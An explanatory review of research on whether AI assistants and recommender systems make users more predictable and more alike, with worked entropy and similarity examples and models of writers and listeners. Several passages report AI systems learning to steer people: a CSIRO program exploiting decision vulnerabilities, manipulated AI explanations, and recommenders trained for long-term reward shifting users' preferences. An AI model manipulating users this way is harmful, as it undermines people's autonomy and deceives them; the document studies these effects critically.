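# Do AI Assistants Make Their Users More Predictable and More Alike Over Time?

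## What "more predictable" and "more alike" mean

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as songs, videos or news stories, for each user. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot or writing tool that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. More than a billion people use such models every week, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). Researchers study whether, over long use of these systems, each user's behaviour becomes easier to predict and whether users become more like one another. These questions need different measurements, and users can become more predictable while becoming less alike, or the reverse.

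Some worry that if people become more alike, groups will lose variety they need. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) cites research in which groups of people who reason in different ways outperformed groups of the most capable individuals. If everyone drafts with the same few models, a group probably has fewer different ideas to combine. The paper also grants that less variety can have benefits. For instance, a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak a nonstandard dialect.

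The worry about predictability is that people are easier to steer when others can foresee their behaviour. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a language model with information about a user's values, biases and emotional weak points could tailor its persuasion to that user and gradually shift what they want. Some of this already works in the laboratory. *AIs influence on human decision making* (2021), a news release from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes three experiments in which people played games against a computer. The program learned vulnerabilities in their decision-making from their responses, then steered them toward particular actions. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) built a model of how people weigh an AI's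 recommendation and its explanation, and used it to alter the explanations. People's decisions moved toward the intended target, often without their noticing anything odd.

Neither set of experiments tested whether using AI makes people more predictable. They show how useful a good model of a person is to someone who wants to influence that person. Influencing someone also takes more than predicting them. For example, if a listener plays jazz whatever an app suggests, the app can predict her choice perfectly but cannot change it.

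### How the software could narrow a user

A typical recommender uses records of what a user has played, clicked or bought, and often the records of other users with similar histories, to estimate which items the user will like. It puts those items at the top. The user picks mostly from what is on the screen, and the recommender uses that pick in its next ranking, so somebody who plays jazz on Monday sees more jazz on Tuesday.

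That loop can narrow each user's choices in a different way, but favoring popular items can steer all users toward the same ones. When many people have already chosen an item, the software may rank it high for everyone. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) find that earlier researchers mostly attribute users becoming alike to this favoring of popular items. Recommendations can also widen a user's range by turning up things the user would never have found otherwise.

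A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Sourati and colleagues explain that training favours frequent patterns and smooths over rare ones, and that later training on human ratings reduces stylistic variety further. How much this affects the finished text depends on how people use the model. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, some people asked the assistant only for ideas or criticism, some wrote a first paragraph and let it finish, and some had it write the whole essay. Of the 55 participants with access to the assistant, 12 refused to let it generate their essay at all.

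Advice from assistants could also narrow a user's choices. Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist, argues in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences", which nudges people toward conventional choices. An assistant that remembers a user's tastes might keep that user from trying things outside them, while one that gives everybody the same advice would make its users more alike.

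### Two listeners and four genres

Predictability is how well an observer can guess a person's next choice or word from that person's past behavior. Homogenization is a decrease in the differences between people's choices, texts, ideas or opinions. An example shows how one can increase without the other.

Ruth and Karl listen to jazz, rock, folk and classical music, and at first each plays all four equally often. An observer needs two yes-or-no questions to identify the genre of Ruth's next track, first whether it is either jazz or rock, and then which of the two remaining genres it is. Her choice therefore has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy measures uncertainty, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each genre's share of plays. If Ruth gave 70% of her plays to jazz and 10% to each of the others, the entropy of her choice would be about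 1.36 bits, and an observer who always guessed jazz would be right 70% of the time.

Now suppose the streaming service personalizes so heavily that Ruth hears only jazz and Karl only rock. Each listener's entropy drops to zero because their next genre is certain, and the two have nothing in common. If the service instead gives both of them the same shortlist of jazz and rock, and each plays the two genres equally often, each has 1 bit of entropy and they are alike.

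| What they play | Entropy of each listener | Entropy of their plays pooled | Similarity between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play all four genres evenly | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| Ruth plays only jazz, Karl only rock | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Both play jazz and rock evenly | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Both play only jazz | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 |

The last column gives their cosine similarity. Each listener is represented by a list of four shares, so jazz-only Ruth is (1, 0, 0, 0) and rock-only Karl is (0, 1, 0, 0). The similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For shares, the result runs from 0, when two people have no genre in common, to 1, when their proportions are identical. In a larger group, researchers average the similarity over every pair, such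 as the 45 pairs among ten people, to get the mean pairwise similarity.

If the service switched Ruth and Karl from separate genres to the shared shortlist, each would become harder to predict and the two would become alike.

The pooled column measures collective diversity, the variety in the whole group's choices, while individual diversity is the variety in one person's. Pooled entropy equals the average entropy of the individuals plus a term for how much they differ (here 0, 1, 0 and 0 bits). Collective diversity can therefore fall because each person's choices narrow or because people converge. It fell from 2 bits to 1 when Ruth and Karl each settled on a different option, and it would have fallen by the same amount if both had moved to the shortlist. A report that a platform's users "lost diversity" therefore doesn't show whether each person's choices narrowed or people converged.

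Anwar and colleagues make the same distinction for items placed on a numerical genre scale. Intra-user diversity is the variance of what one user consumes, averaged over users. Inter-user diversity is the variance of the users' averages. They define the filter bubble effect, the tendency of people with different tastes to end up consuming separate sets of items, as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity. Averages can mislead here because a viewer who watches only films from the middle of the scale and one who alternates between the extremes have the same average but no films in common.

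Shares also ignore order. If Karl strictly alternates jazz and rock, the entropy of his shares is 1 bit, yet anybody who heard the last track knows the genre of the next. Versions of entropy that take order into account avoid this problem, and researchers can use them to calculate an upper limit on how often any predictor could be right.

### Likeness between texts

For texts, researchers usually use a model called an encoder to turn each document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The researchers then average the cosine over all pairs of texts, as with the listeners.

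The resulting similarity score means little by itself. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, ran the same Reddit comments through three encoders, and the average similarity of random pairs was 0.924 with one, 0.520 with another and 0.111 with the third. So an average of 0.9 may be no higher than unrelated comments would get. The score also depends on text length. Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and cut each to its first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. With the encoder that gave the highest scores, similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, even though the writers and topics were the same.

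That rise is eight times as large as a shift that Liu had earlier interpreted as conservative Reddit users becoming more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the reported gap between conservatives and liberals remained. Experiments in which everyone writes about the same amount are less prone to this problem than studies that follow a website for years.

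### Style, meaning, choice and opinion

People can become more alike in one respect but not in another. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) therefore treats homogenization as definable only once one has decided which differences matter in a given setting. Four kinds of difference recur in the research: the style of a text, its meaning, the choices people make, and their opinions.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared the style and meaning of 61,565 code submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete on the same machine-learning problem. He measured style from short runs of code, and meaning (the approach a program takes) with an encoder built for code. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, submissions to the same contest grew more alike in style, but their similarity in approach did not change significantly. Many programs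 need a "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes their chance steps repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set one used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Burtch's explanation is that contestants tell the assistant which method they want and leave the small choices to it, so it uses its defaults.

The finding on approach is less secure than the one on style. Burtch's margin of error for the change in average pairwise distance between approaches is wide enough to include a decline as steep as the one for style. Contests with more AI-written code comments also had somewhat more similar approaches, though this association was about half as strong as the one for style. His other measure, the number of independent directions a contest's submissions span, supports the finding better because it fell clearly for style but not for approach.

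*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that polishing texts with models preserves their core content but cuts the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%. But Abdulhai and colleagues found that meaning changed too. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, an assistant. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how heavily to use the assistant, though, and people without firm views may have used it most.

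Their other test does not have that weakness. They took 86 essays that students had drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had three models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. Even when told to fix only the grammar, the models changed the meaning, and the changes tended to be in the same direction. The students' own revisions were smaller and went in different directions.

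None of this measures opinion. A writer can hand in a neutral essay and go on believing what she believed before.

### Changes in output and changes in people

Assisted output is what people produce with the AI available, and unassisted output is what they produce without it. Assisted output can become uniform while the people stay the same, so checking whether they have changed requires looking at their unassisted output. An effect of earlier AI use that persists in unassisted output is a carry-over. The same distinction applies to choices. If Ruth's service shut down and she returned to all four genres, the service had narrowed her listening without changing her taste. If she kept to jazz, that would be some evidence of a preference shift, a change in what she wants rather than in what the service shows her.

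An experiment that randomly gives half its participants an assistant for an afternoon can show that the assistant caused a difference that afternoon, but not whether the difference grows over months of use. To learn that, researchers have to follow people over time, while other things in their lives also change. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) cites a study of film viewing in which even people who did not follow recommendations showed the narrowing that critics blame on recommenders. The membership of a group can also change. Kaggle submissions might have grown more alike only because newcomers who rely on AI joined, so Burtch also looked only at contestants who had submitted code before ChatGPT and compared each one's later work with their earlier work. Their code still converged in style but not in approach.

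Such studies need a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of how the same users would have behaved without the system. Non-users are the obvious comparison group, but the system may affect them indirectly. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, quotes Sourati as saying that he would feel pressure to conform if many people around him thought and spoke in a certain way. If non-users change in the same direction as users, comparing the two groups will understate the effect.

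### The worry in its fullest form

In a 2026 review, published as an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati and colleagues make the broadest case that language models homogenize people. Models learn from text that overrepresents some languages and viewpoints, and training amplifies whatever is common in it. Hundreds of millions of people then use the same few models. They adopt the models' habits of expression and reasoning, and their writing becomes training data for later models. Sourati and colleagues argue that schools, books and search engines had a different effect because people still had to work through the ideas themselves, whereas a language model supplies finished reasoning.

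Others expect culture to stay diverse. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* on a *Nature* feature, cites the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi's view that globalization has reduced the number of languages while new small-scale cultures keep appearing. It also describes people who now avoid words that sound like AI.

The review covers style, perspective and reasoning, but much of its evidence concerns the models themselves. In one study, GPT-3.5 answered a values survey 1,000 times with far less variation than people from different cultures show. This matters for users only if they adopt what the model produces. Other evidence concerns what people produce with a model's help, such as texts they had it polish, or ideas that they developed with ChatGPT and that were more similar across participants. The main evidence for a change in what people think is an experiment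 in which participants wrote with a model built to favor one view of social media, then moved toward that view in a later attitude survey. The review notes a lack of studies that track people's memory and reasoning over time.

Nearly all of this is about likeness. The review's closest finding on predictability suggests a decrease, because an author's politics, personality, gender or age is harder to infer after a model has polished the text. But inferring an author's traits is a different task from predicting what a known person will write next, and the same polishing could make the first harder and the second easier.

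## Why a system might narrow its users: arguments and mathematical models

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender could make its users easier to predict without anyone planning it. He considers software that chooses posts for a social media feed and is trained to get as many clicks as possible.

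Software that chooses posts to get clicks can learn what each user likes and show more of it, but the posts it shows can also change what the user likes. Some of these changes make the user's clicks easier to predict, and the software can then show items the user will almost certainly click. Over a long enough period, software that shifts users in this direction will get more clicks than software that leaves them as they are. Training that rewards clicks will therefore tend to produce software that shifts users. Russell adds that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the shift may be toward extremes.

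This can happen even if the software doesn't understand people or intend to change them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the book in the *Alignment Newsletter*, notes that the argument covers algorithms with little intelligence. When researchers say a system has an "incentive" to do something, they mean only that doing it would raise the system's score.

Which recommendations get the most plays can depend on the period over which plays are counted. Suppose Ruth, the listener from the earlier example, now wants rock 40% of the time, jazz 30%, and folk and classical 15% each, and plays a recommended track only if it is in the genre she wants at that moment. A service that always recommends rock gets 40 plays per 100 recommendations, while one that always recommends jazz gets only 30 from the first 100. But suppose those 100 jazz tracks change her taste, so that she then wants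 jazz 70% of the time and each other genre 10%. Over 1,000 recommendations, always recommending rock would get 400 plays and always recommending jazz would get 660, with jazz moving ahead after about 133 recommendations. The change in taste also lowers the entropy of Ruth's choice from 1.87 bits to 1.36, which makes her easier to predict.

### What the argument assumes

Russell's argument holds only if training counts clicks far enough into the future. If the service counted only the first 100 recommendations, it would get more clicks by recommending rock. The argument also holds only if recommendations can change what users want. If Ruth went on wanting jazz 30% of the time, recommending jazz would never get more clicks than recommending rock.

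Finally, predictability has to increase clicks. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but has no value to the platform. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the danger slightly differently, as machines gradually molding people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. But people can be easy to satisfy without being predictable. A listener who is happy with any track may still choose her own music as unpredictably as ever. So a system that maximizes clicks has an incentive to narrow people's tastes only if narrow tastes bring more clicks than broad, undemanding ones.

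In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell goes further and says that click-maximizing algorithms *will* learn to make people more predictable. He cites a *Wired* article that he co-wrote. The argument by itself shows only that such an incentive can exist, not how large it is. Changing what people want may be so slow and unreliable that a system gains far more by finding things they already like.

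This incentive would also be hard to recognize from its results. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing the video *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, guessed that training would select the same software even if extreme political content did not make people more predictable, because such content also gets clicks in the short term. If that is right, a feed could make its users more extreme without their predictability playing any part.

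### Systems trained only for the next click

An important objection is that many recommenders optimize only the next click. What Ruth plays later doesn't count toward such a system's score, so switching her from rock to jazz would only lower it.

This objection doesn't cover every recommender. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a trend toward optimizing long-term engagement, often with reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to collect reward over time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that training for long-term reward gives systems a direct incentive to shift users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard reinforcement learning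 algorithm learned to shift the preferences of simulated users.

Making a system short-sighted on purpose can fail to stop it from changing its users, as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. For example, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that the same predictions come true more often. The second way works even if the audience doesn't click more.

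Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a system behaves as if the incentive did not exist, for instance because training never credits the system with the later effects of its actions. They built two "unit tests" to check whether changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. The tests are problems so simple that a system would almost certainly exploit any incentive its training revealed.

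In one of the tests, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B. The error is the squared distance between guess and outcome, and both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But whenever the system guesses more than 0.5 for B, A stops being random at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error on B now but removes all the expected error on A at the next step. The system passes if it keeps guessing zero, as a short-sighted system should.

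The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In this version, the system plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A system that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the training to count only the current round, so a system passes the test by defecting. Cooperation would mean that it had learned to give up reward now for more later, despite this training.

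Systems with ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a system learn side by side. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. With large populations, systems often failed the tests, even though each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. A copy that happens to cooperate raises its own reward in the next round, so it's likely to score high enough to be duplicated. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacements.

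A system can also fail without any such selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much each action is worth, failed the game in three of five runs even though it counted only the current round's reward. In those runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because the system usually repeats its last move, most of its cooperation comes right after earlier cooperation, when rewards are higher. It then attributes the higher reward to the current move instead of the previous one.

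Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender scored on accuracy. They assumed that seeing an article on a topic increases a reader's interest in that topic, and that people use the service less when its top articles don't interest them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the make-up of the audience also changed faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those with population-based training caused more change if accuracy was above 60% and less if it was below.

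After a few hundred steps, the audience usually contained only one type of reader. An audience can therefore become more alike partly because people who differ leave.

The researchers built these reader responses into the simulation, so it can't test whether real readers respond this way. It does show that the training method affects how much a system changes its audience, even when the score stays the same. This probably matters outside the simulation, because companies also select among systems. If a company runs two versions of a recommender for several months and keeps the one with more clicks, it may end up selecting for long-term effects on users that neither version's training took into account.

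Krueger and colleagues tried a fix called context swapping, which moves each system between separate copies of the environment so that it can't benefit from its own earlier actions. In the unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one set-up. Context swapping did not work well for the news recommender.

### Tastes that follow recommendations

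Recommendations could also narrow people's tastes even if the system has no incentive to narrow them. If people grow fonder of whatever they enjoy, showing them more of it may be enough. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) works out the consequences of assuming that tastes change this way.

They represent a person's taste as a list of numbers, *p*, and each item as another list, *q*. Each number stands for an attribute such as a genre, and every list has length 1. The person's affinity for an item, written p·q, is the cosine similarity from the earlier example with Ruth and Karl, except that it can now be negative, down to −1 for an item that is the exact opposite of the person's taste. After each recommendation, the taste changes according to this rule:

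new p = p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

The number η sets how strongly one recommendation affects the person's taste. Their taste moves toward the item if they like it and away if they dislike it, and it moves further the more strongly they feel.

Suppose a listener prefers folk to jazz, with affinities of 0.87 and 0.5, and η is 0.1. The service recommends only jazz, which requires no information about her preferences. Her affinity for jazz rises to 0.83 after 10 recommendations. After 20, it is 0.97, and her affinity for folk has dropped to 0.25. Each recommendation divides the tangent of the angle between her taste and jazz by 1 + η, which is 1.1 here.

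Dean and Morgenstern prove that this works for any item a person likes even slightly. They measure a recommender's "regret", the total by which its ratings fall short of a perfect score of 1. If it keeps recommending one such item, its regret never exceeds a fixed limit. In the jazz example, the regret totals about 4.5, mostly from the first 10 recommendations. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a recommender has identified what someone already liked, because its recommendations may have created that preference.

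The effect on a whole population depends on whether everyone sees the same content. Earlier researchers applied the same rule to people who all see the same content and found that the population splits into two opposite camps. Dean and Morgenstern instead let the service give each person the item closest to their taste. Everyone near a given item then drifts toward it, and the differences among them disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". Each person becomes easier to predict and more like the others in their cluster, but the clusters stay separate. Two people with almost the same taste can grow apart if they start on opposite sides of the line between two clusters.

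A service could avoid this by varying what it recommends. Suppose a listener's taste lies halfway between two fairly similar styles. Recommending only one would move her taste all the way to that style, but choosing between them at random with equal probability would keep it roughly in the middle. Dean and Morgenstern show how to calculate the right probabilities for larger sets of items. The method needs suitable items on different sides of the person's taste. Their proof also assumes that each recommendation affects people less than the one before. If people stay equally sensitive, their tastes never fully settle.

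It's less clear that a service should try to keep people's tastes from changing, since people also change their minds because of good arguments or new experiences. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove a system's incentive to change preferences rather than give it an incentive to preserve them, which could interfere with changes people would have made anyway.

### Writers who share an assistant

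For writing, the most complete mathematical treatment comes from Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. They describe a writer's style by how often the writer uses each of many features, such as particular words or sentence patterns. At every step, the writer sees the assistant's suggestions and adjusts:

new p = (1 − α)p + α[(1 − λ)r + λq]

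Here p is how often the writer currently uses a feature, r is how often they would prefer to use it, q is how often the assistant uses it, and α is how quickly the writer adapts. The conformity weight λ runs from 0, for a writer who sticks to their own preferences, to 1, for one who adopts the assistant's style completely.

The expression in square brackets is a target between the writer's preferred style and the assistant's. Each step moves the writer a share α of the remaining distance to it, so if the assistant doesn't change, the writer ends up at (1 − λ)r + λq. The speed α affects only how soon the writer gets there.

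Suppose two authors, Mona and Theo, are choosing between "however" and "but". Mona prefers "however" 80% of the time and Theo 20%. Their assistant uses it 60% of the time, and λ is 0.5 for both. Mona ends up at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and Theo at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The gap between them has halved, from 0.6 to 0.3.

It would have halved whatever the assistant's habits were. When all writers have the same λ, the gap between any two of them shrinks to 1 − λ times the gap between their preferred styles, and the assistant's style determines only where they end up.

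Although Mona and Theo have become more alike, each has also become harder to predict. The entropy of Mona's choice rises from 0.72 bits to 0.88, and that of Theo's from 0.72 to 0.97, because both now use the two words more evenly. A more one-sided assistant would make them easier to predict. If it used "however" 95% of the time and λ were 0.9, Mona would end up using it 93.5% of the time and Theo 87.5%, with entropies of 0.35 and 0.54 bits. So a shared assistant can make people more alike while making each more or less predictable, depending on how varied its writing is.

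### Retraining and personalization

So far the assistant has stayed the same. In practice its developer may retrain it on text that its users have written, and Thejaswi and colleagues add a second rule for this:

new q = βq + (1 − β) × the weighted average of the authors' new styles

The number β is the share of its old style that the assistant keeps. If Mona's and Theo's texts count equally, the assistant moves from 0.6 to 0.5, the average of their preferences. Mona then settles at 0.65 and Theo at 0.35, so the gap between them is still 0.3.

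Training the model on its own users' writing does not draw the two authors closer and closer together here, contrary to a common fear, because their own preferences keep pulling them back. But the result also depends on retraining that reproduces the average of their styles exactly. Sourati and colleagues describe real training as amplifying what is already common, an effect the equations leave out.

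The result also requires everyone to conform equally. Suppose Mona gives the assistant's style a weight of 0.9 and Theo gives it 0.1. With a fixed assistant, Mona settles at 0.62 and Theo at 0.24, a gap of 0.38. With retraining, the assistant moves to 0.26, and they settle at about 0.31 and 0.21, a gap of 0.11. Theo hardly changes, so retraining moves the assistant close to his preferences, and Mona moves with it. In a larger group, the writers who resist the assistant most would have the most influence on what it recommends to everyone else.

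A developer could instead give each author a personalized assistant. In this version, each assistant learns from a mixture of its own author's text and the average of everyone's text. The share of the author's own text is ρ. When everyone has the same λ, the final gap is the original gap multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). For Mona and Theo, again with λ at 0.5 and equal weights, the possibilities are:

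| Assistant | Assistant's final use of "however" | Mona | Theo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Shared and fixed | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Shared and retrained | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Personalized, ρ = 0.5 | 0.60 for Mona, 0.40 for Theo | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Personalized, ρ = 1 | 0.80 for Mona, 0.20 for Theo | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors with 10 features and varying levels of conformity. They measured diversity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two authors have identical styles and grows as their styles become more different. After 200 steps, the average divergence across all pairs of authors was about 0.057 when the assistants learned only from the group, and 0.171 when each learned only from its own author.

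Personalization thus preserves differences between writers, but it can also make a writer more predictable. With complete personalization, Mona goes back to using "however" 80% of the time, which makes her easier to predict than she was with the shared assistant.

### The price of monoculture

In these equations, λ is given. Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much conformity writers would choose, and whether their choices would be good for writers as a group. They assume that each author weighs three things. Writing like the assistant has a benefit of size b, because readers may find the text clearer and more polished. Departing from one's preferred style has a drawback of size c, and standing out from other authors has a benefit of size θ. All three depend on squared distances between the final styles. To keep the mathematics simple, they also assume that each author differs from the assistant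 in ways unrelated to how the others differ from it.

If every author has the same b, c and θ, each does best by choosing

λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c)

or zero if b is no larger than θ. The total benefit to all authors is greatest at a lower level,

λ = (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c)

or zero if b is no larger than 2θ. The extra θ appears because a difference between two authors benefits both of them. When Mona moves toward the assistant's style, she takes into account that she will stand out less from Theo. She ignores that Theo will also stand out less from her. Even an author who refuses to use the assistant loses some distinctiveness when the others conform.

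For example, suppose c and θ are both 1. If b is 3, each author chooses a λ of 2/3, although 1/2 would be best for the group. If b is 2, each chooses 1/2, although the group would be better off with no conformity. In both cases, each author has picked the best option for themselves.

The "price of monoculture" is the diversity at the group's best level of conformity divided by the diversity when authors choose for themselves. Diversity is based on squared distances, so it is proportional to (1 − λ)². The ratio is (1/2)²/(1/3)² = 2.25 when b is 3, and 1/(1/2)² = 4 when b is 2. It never exceeds (1 + θ/c)², but this limit grows without bound as standing out becomes more valuable relative to what authors lose by giving up their own style.

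Some conformity can still be good for the group. When b is 3, the group does best if everyone moves halfway toward the assistant. If authors place no value on standing out, θ is zero, the price is 1, and they conform exactly as much as is best for the group. But the calculation includes only the authors' own benefits. If readers also gain from variety, the best level of conformity is lower still.

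The result can reverse when authors share the same quirks. Suppose two authors depart from the assistant's style in the same way, but one is closer to it. If the closer author conforms further, the difference between the two grows, and the other author gains.

How much this matters depends on what writers value. Thejaswi and colleagues chose their numbers to compare cases, not to estimate how real writers behave. Their model covers only style, and it leaves out colleagues, editors and everything else writers read.

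### What the equations can and cannot settle

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers design and audit AI systems using models that specify both how a system's output changes each user and how the user's behavior changes the system. Developers could use these models to build simulators, monitor deployed systems, predict the effects of a different design and choose interventions. Most of the models in the paper's review of recommender research aim to predict or control effects on society. Fewer help specify interactions for simulators or monitor them with data.

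A mathematical model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. Dean and Morgenstern, for example, prove that tastes can collapse even when nothing rewards the system for changing them. Models can also correct intuitions, for instance by showing that retraining moves the shared norm but need not bring writers closer together. They also let researchers compare designs with everything else held equal, which is very hard to do with real users.

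But these models' conclusions depend on assumptions about people that can't be checked mathematically. Dean and Morgenstern assume that people grow fonder of what they enjoy, yet they also cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations. If boredom is the stronger effect, repeatedly recommending jazz will push a listener away from it. Even if the models get the direction of the effect right, they don't give the size of η for a real listener or λ for a real writer, so we can't use them to predict how long the effect would take.

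The two models also differ in what they predict when people stop using the system. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, recommendations change a listener's taste, so if she has moved toward jazz, she stays there after she cancels the service. Thejaswi and colleagues treat a writer's preferred style as fixed, so if Mona and Theo stopped using their assistant, λ would drop to zero and they would gradually return to 0.8 and 0.2. Studies of whether an assistant's influence persists in people's unassisted writing could show which model is more accurate.

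## Simulations of recommender feedback loops

A simulation can run actual recommendation software on hundreds or thousands of artificial users, which makes it closer to a real platform than equations that describe a single taste. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers turn to simulations because companies keep most of their data private and the available data cover short periods. Results from live platforms are also hard to reproduce. Researchers can also rerun a simulation with users who ignore the recommendations, which provides a counterfactual baseline.

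In each cycle of a typical simulation, the software recommends items and each artificial user picks one by a rule the researchers wrote. The simulation logs the picks and later retrains the software on them. Suppose Ruth picks two jazz tracks in January. In February the software ranks jazz higher for her, but the log doesn't show whether she picked those tracks because she loves jazz or because they were at the top of her list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt call this problem "algorithmic confounding" in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018).

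### Users whose tastes never change

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users for 100 rounds, adding 10 new items each round. Every user had fixed tastes and consumed one item per round, without repeats. Users could foresee about 98% of the enjoyment an item would give them, and they favored items near the top of the list.

The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender. The first ranks items by popularity, the second matches items' attributes to a user's past picks, the third uses the picks of a user's friends, and the fourth (matrix factorization) infers hidden dimensions of taste from everybody's picks. They also included a recommender that ranks items at random and an "ideal" one that ranks them by how much the user would really enjoy them.

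Chaney and colleagues measured homogenization with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two people have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If Ruth and Karl have each played 10 tracks and have 4 in common, their index is 4/16, or 0.25. The researchers paired each user with the one the recommender represented as most similar. They then compared each pair's index with its value under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes would share many items even then.

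When the researchers trained the software only once, halfway through, pairs of users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it every round from round 10 on, pairs became more alike than the ideal under every recommender except the random one. This extra similarity grew with more cycles, without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who got the least enjoyment relative to the ideal were generally those whose behavior had become most like their partner's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose the most, because the software represents them poorly. In a preliminary test, giving the logged picks different weights in training could reduce homogenization and increase enjoyment.

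Part of this result depends on how the researchers paired users. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months replicating the simulation. They at first paired users by their true tastes instead of by the software's model of them, a difference of one line of code. When users were paired by true tastes, matrix factorization and attribute matching made them *less* alike than the ideal recommender did.

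Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable, but each has a weakness. Two users whom the software represents as similar will get similar lists, so some of their overlap is almost automatic. Two users who have similar tastes may overlap less because a poor recommender fails to find what they both like. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids both problems. Every recommender except the random one still made users more alike than the ideal. Popularity ranking had the largest effect and attribute matching the smallest. This is better evidence that the whole group converged, but it doesn't show that each user became easier to predict.

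### Recommenders that change tastes

Chaney and colleagues kept users' tastes fixed, so their recommenders could change only what users did. Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes change, and asked whether a company could predict those changes before releasing a new recommender.

The researchers start with logs of what users saw and picked. They train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from that history. A formula for how people choose then turns the estimate into a prediction of the user's next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the logs. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it produce a list, simulate the user's pick, add both to the history and repeat. They average many such runs to forecast how the new recommender would change people's tastes.

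The paper's logs also come from simulated users, because the researchers wanted to check the network's estimates against true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people. They represented each taste as a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected their feed to satisfy.

The researchers also made users' choices less random around two directions, 80° and especially 270°. Users who choose less randomly pick items that fit their tastes better, and the simulation counts this fit as engagement. The simulation therefore assumes the link between predictability and engagement that Russell's argument depends on. With random recommendations, most users drifted toward 80°. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them to 270° instead, where they were easiest to predict. A short-sighted recommender pushed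 them the same way, but less strongly.

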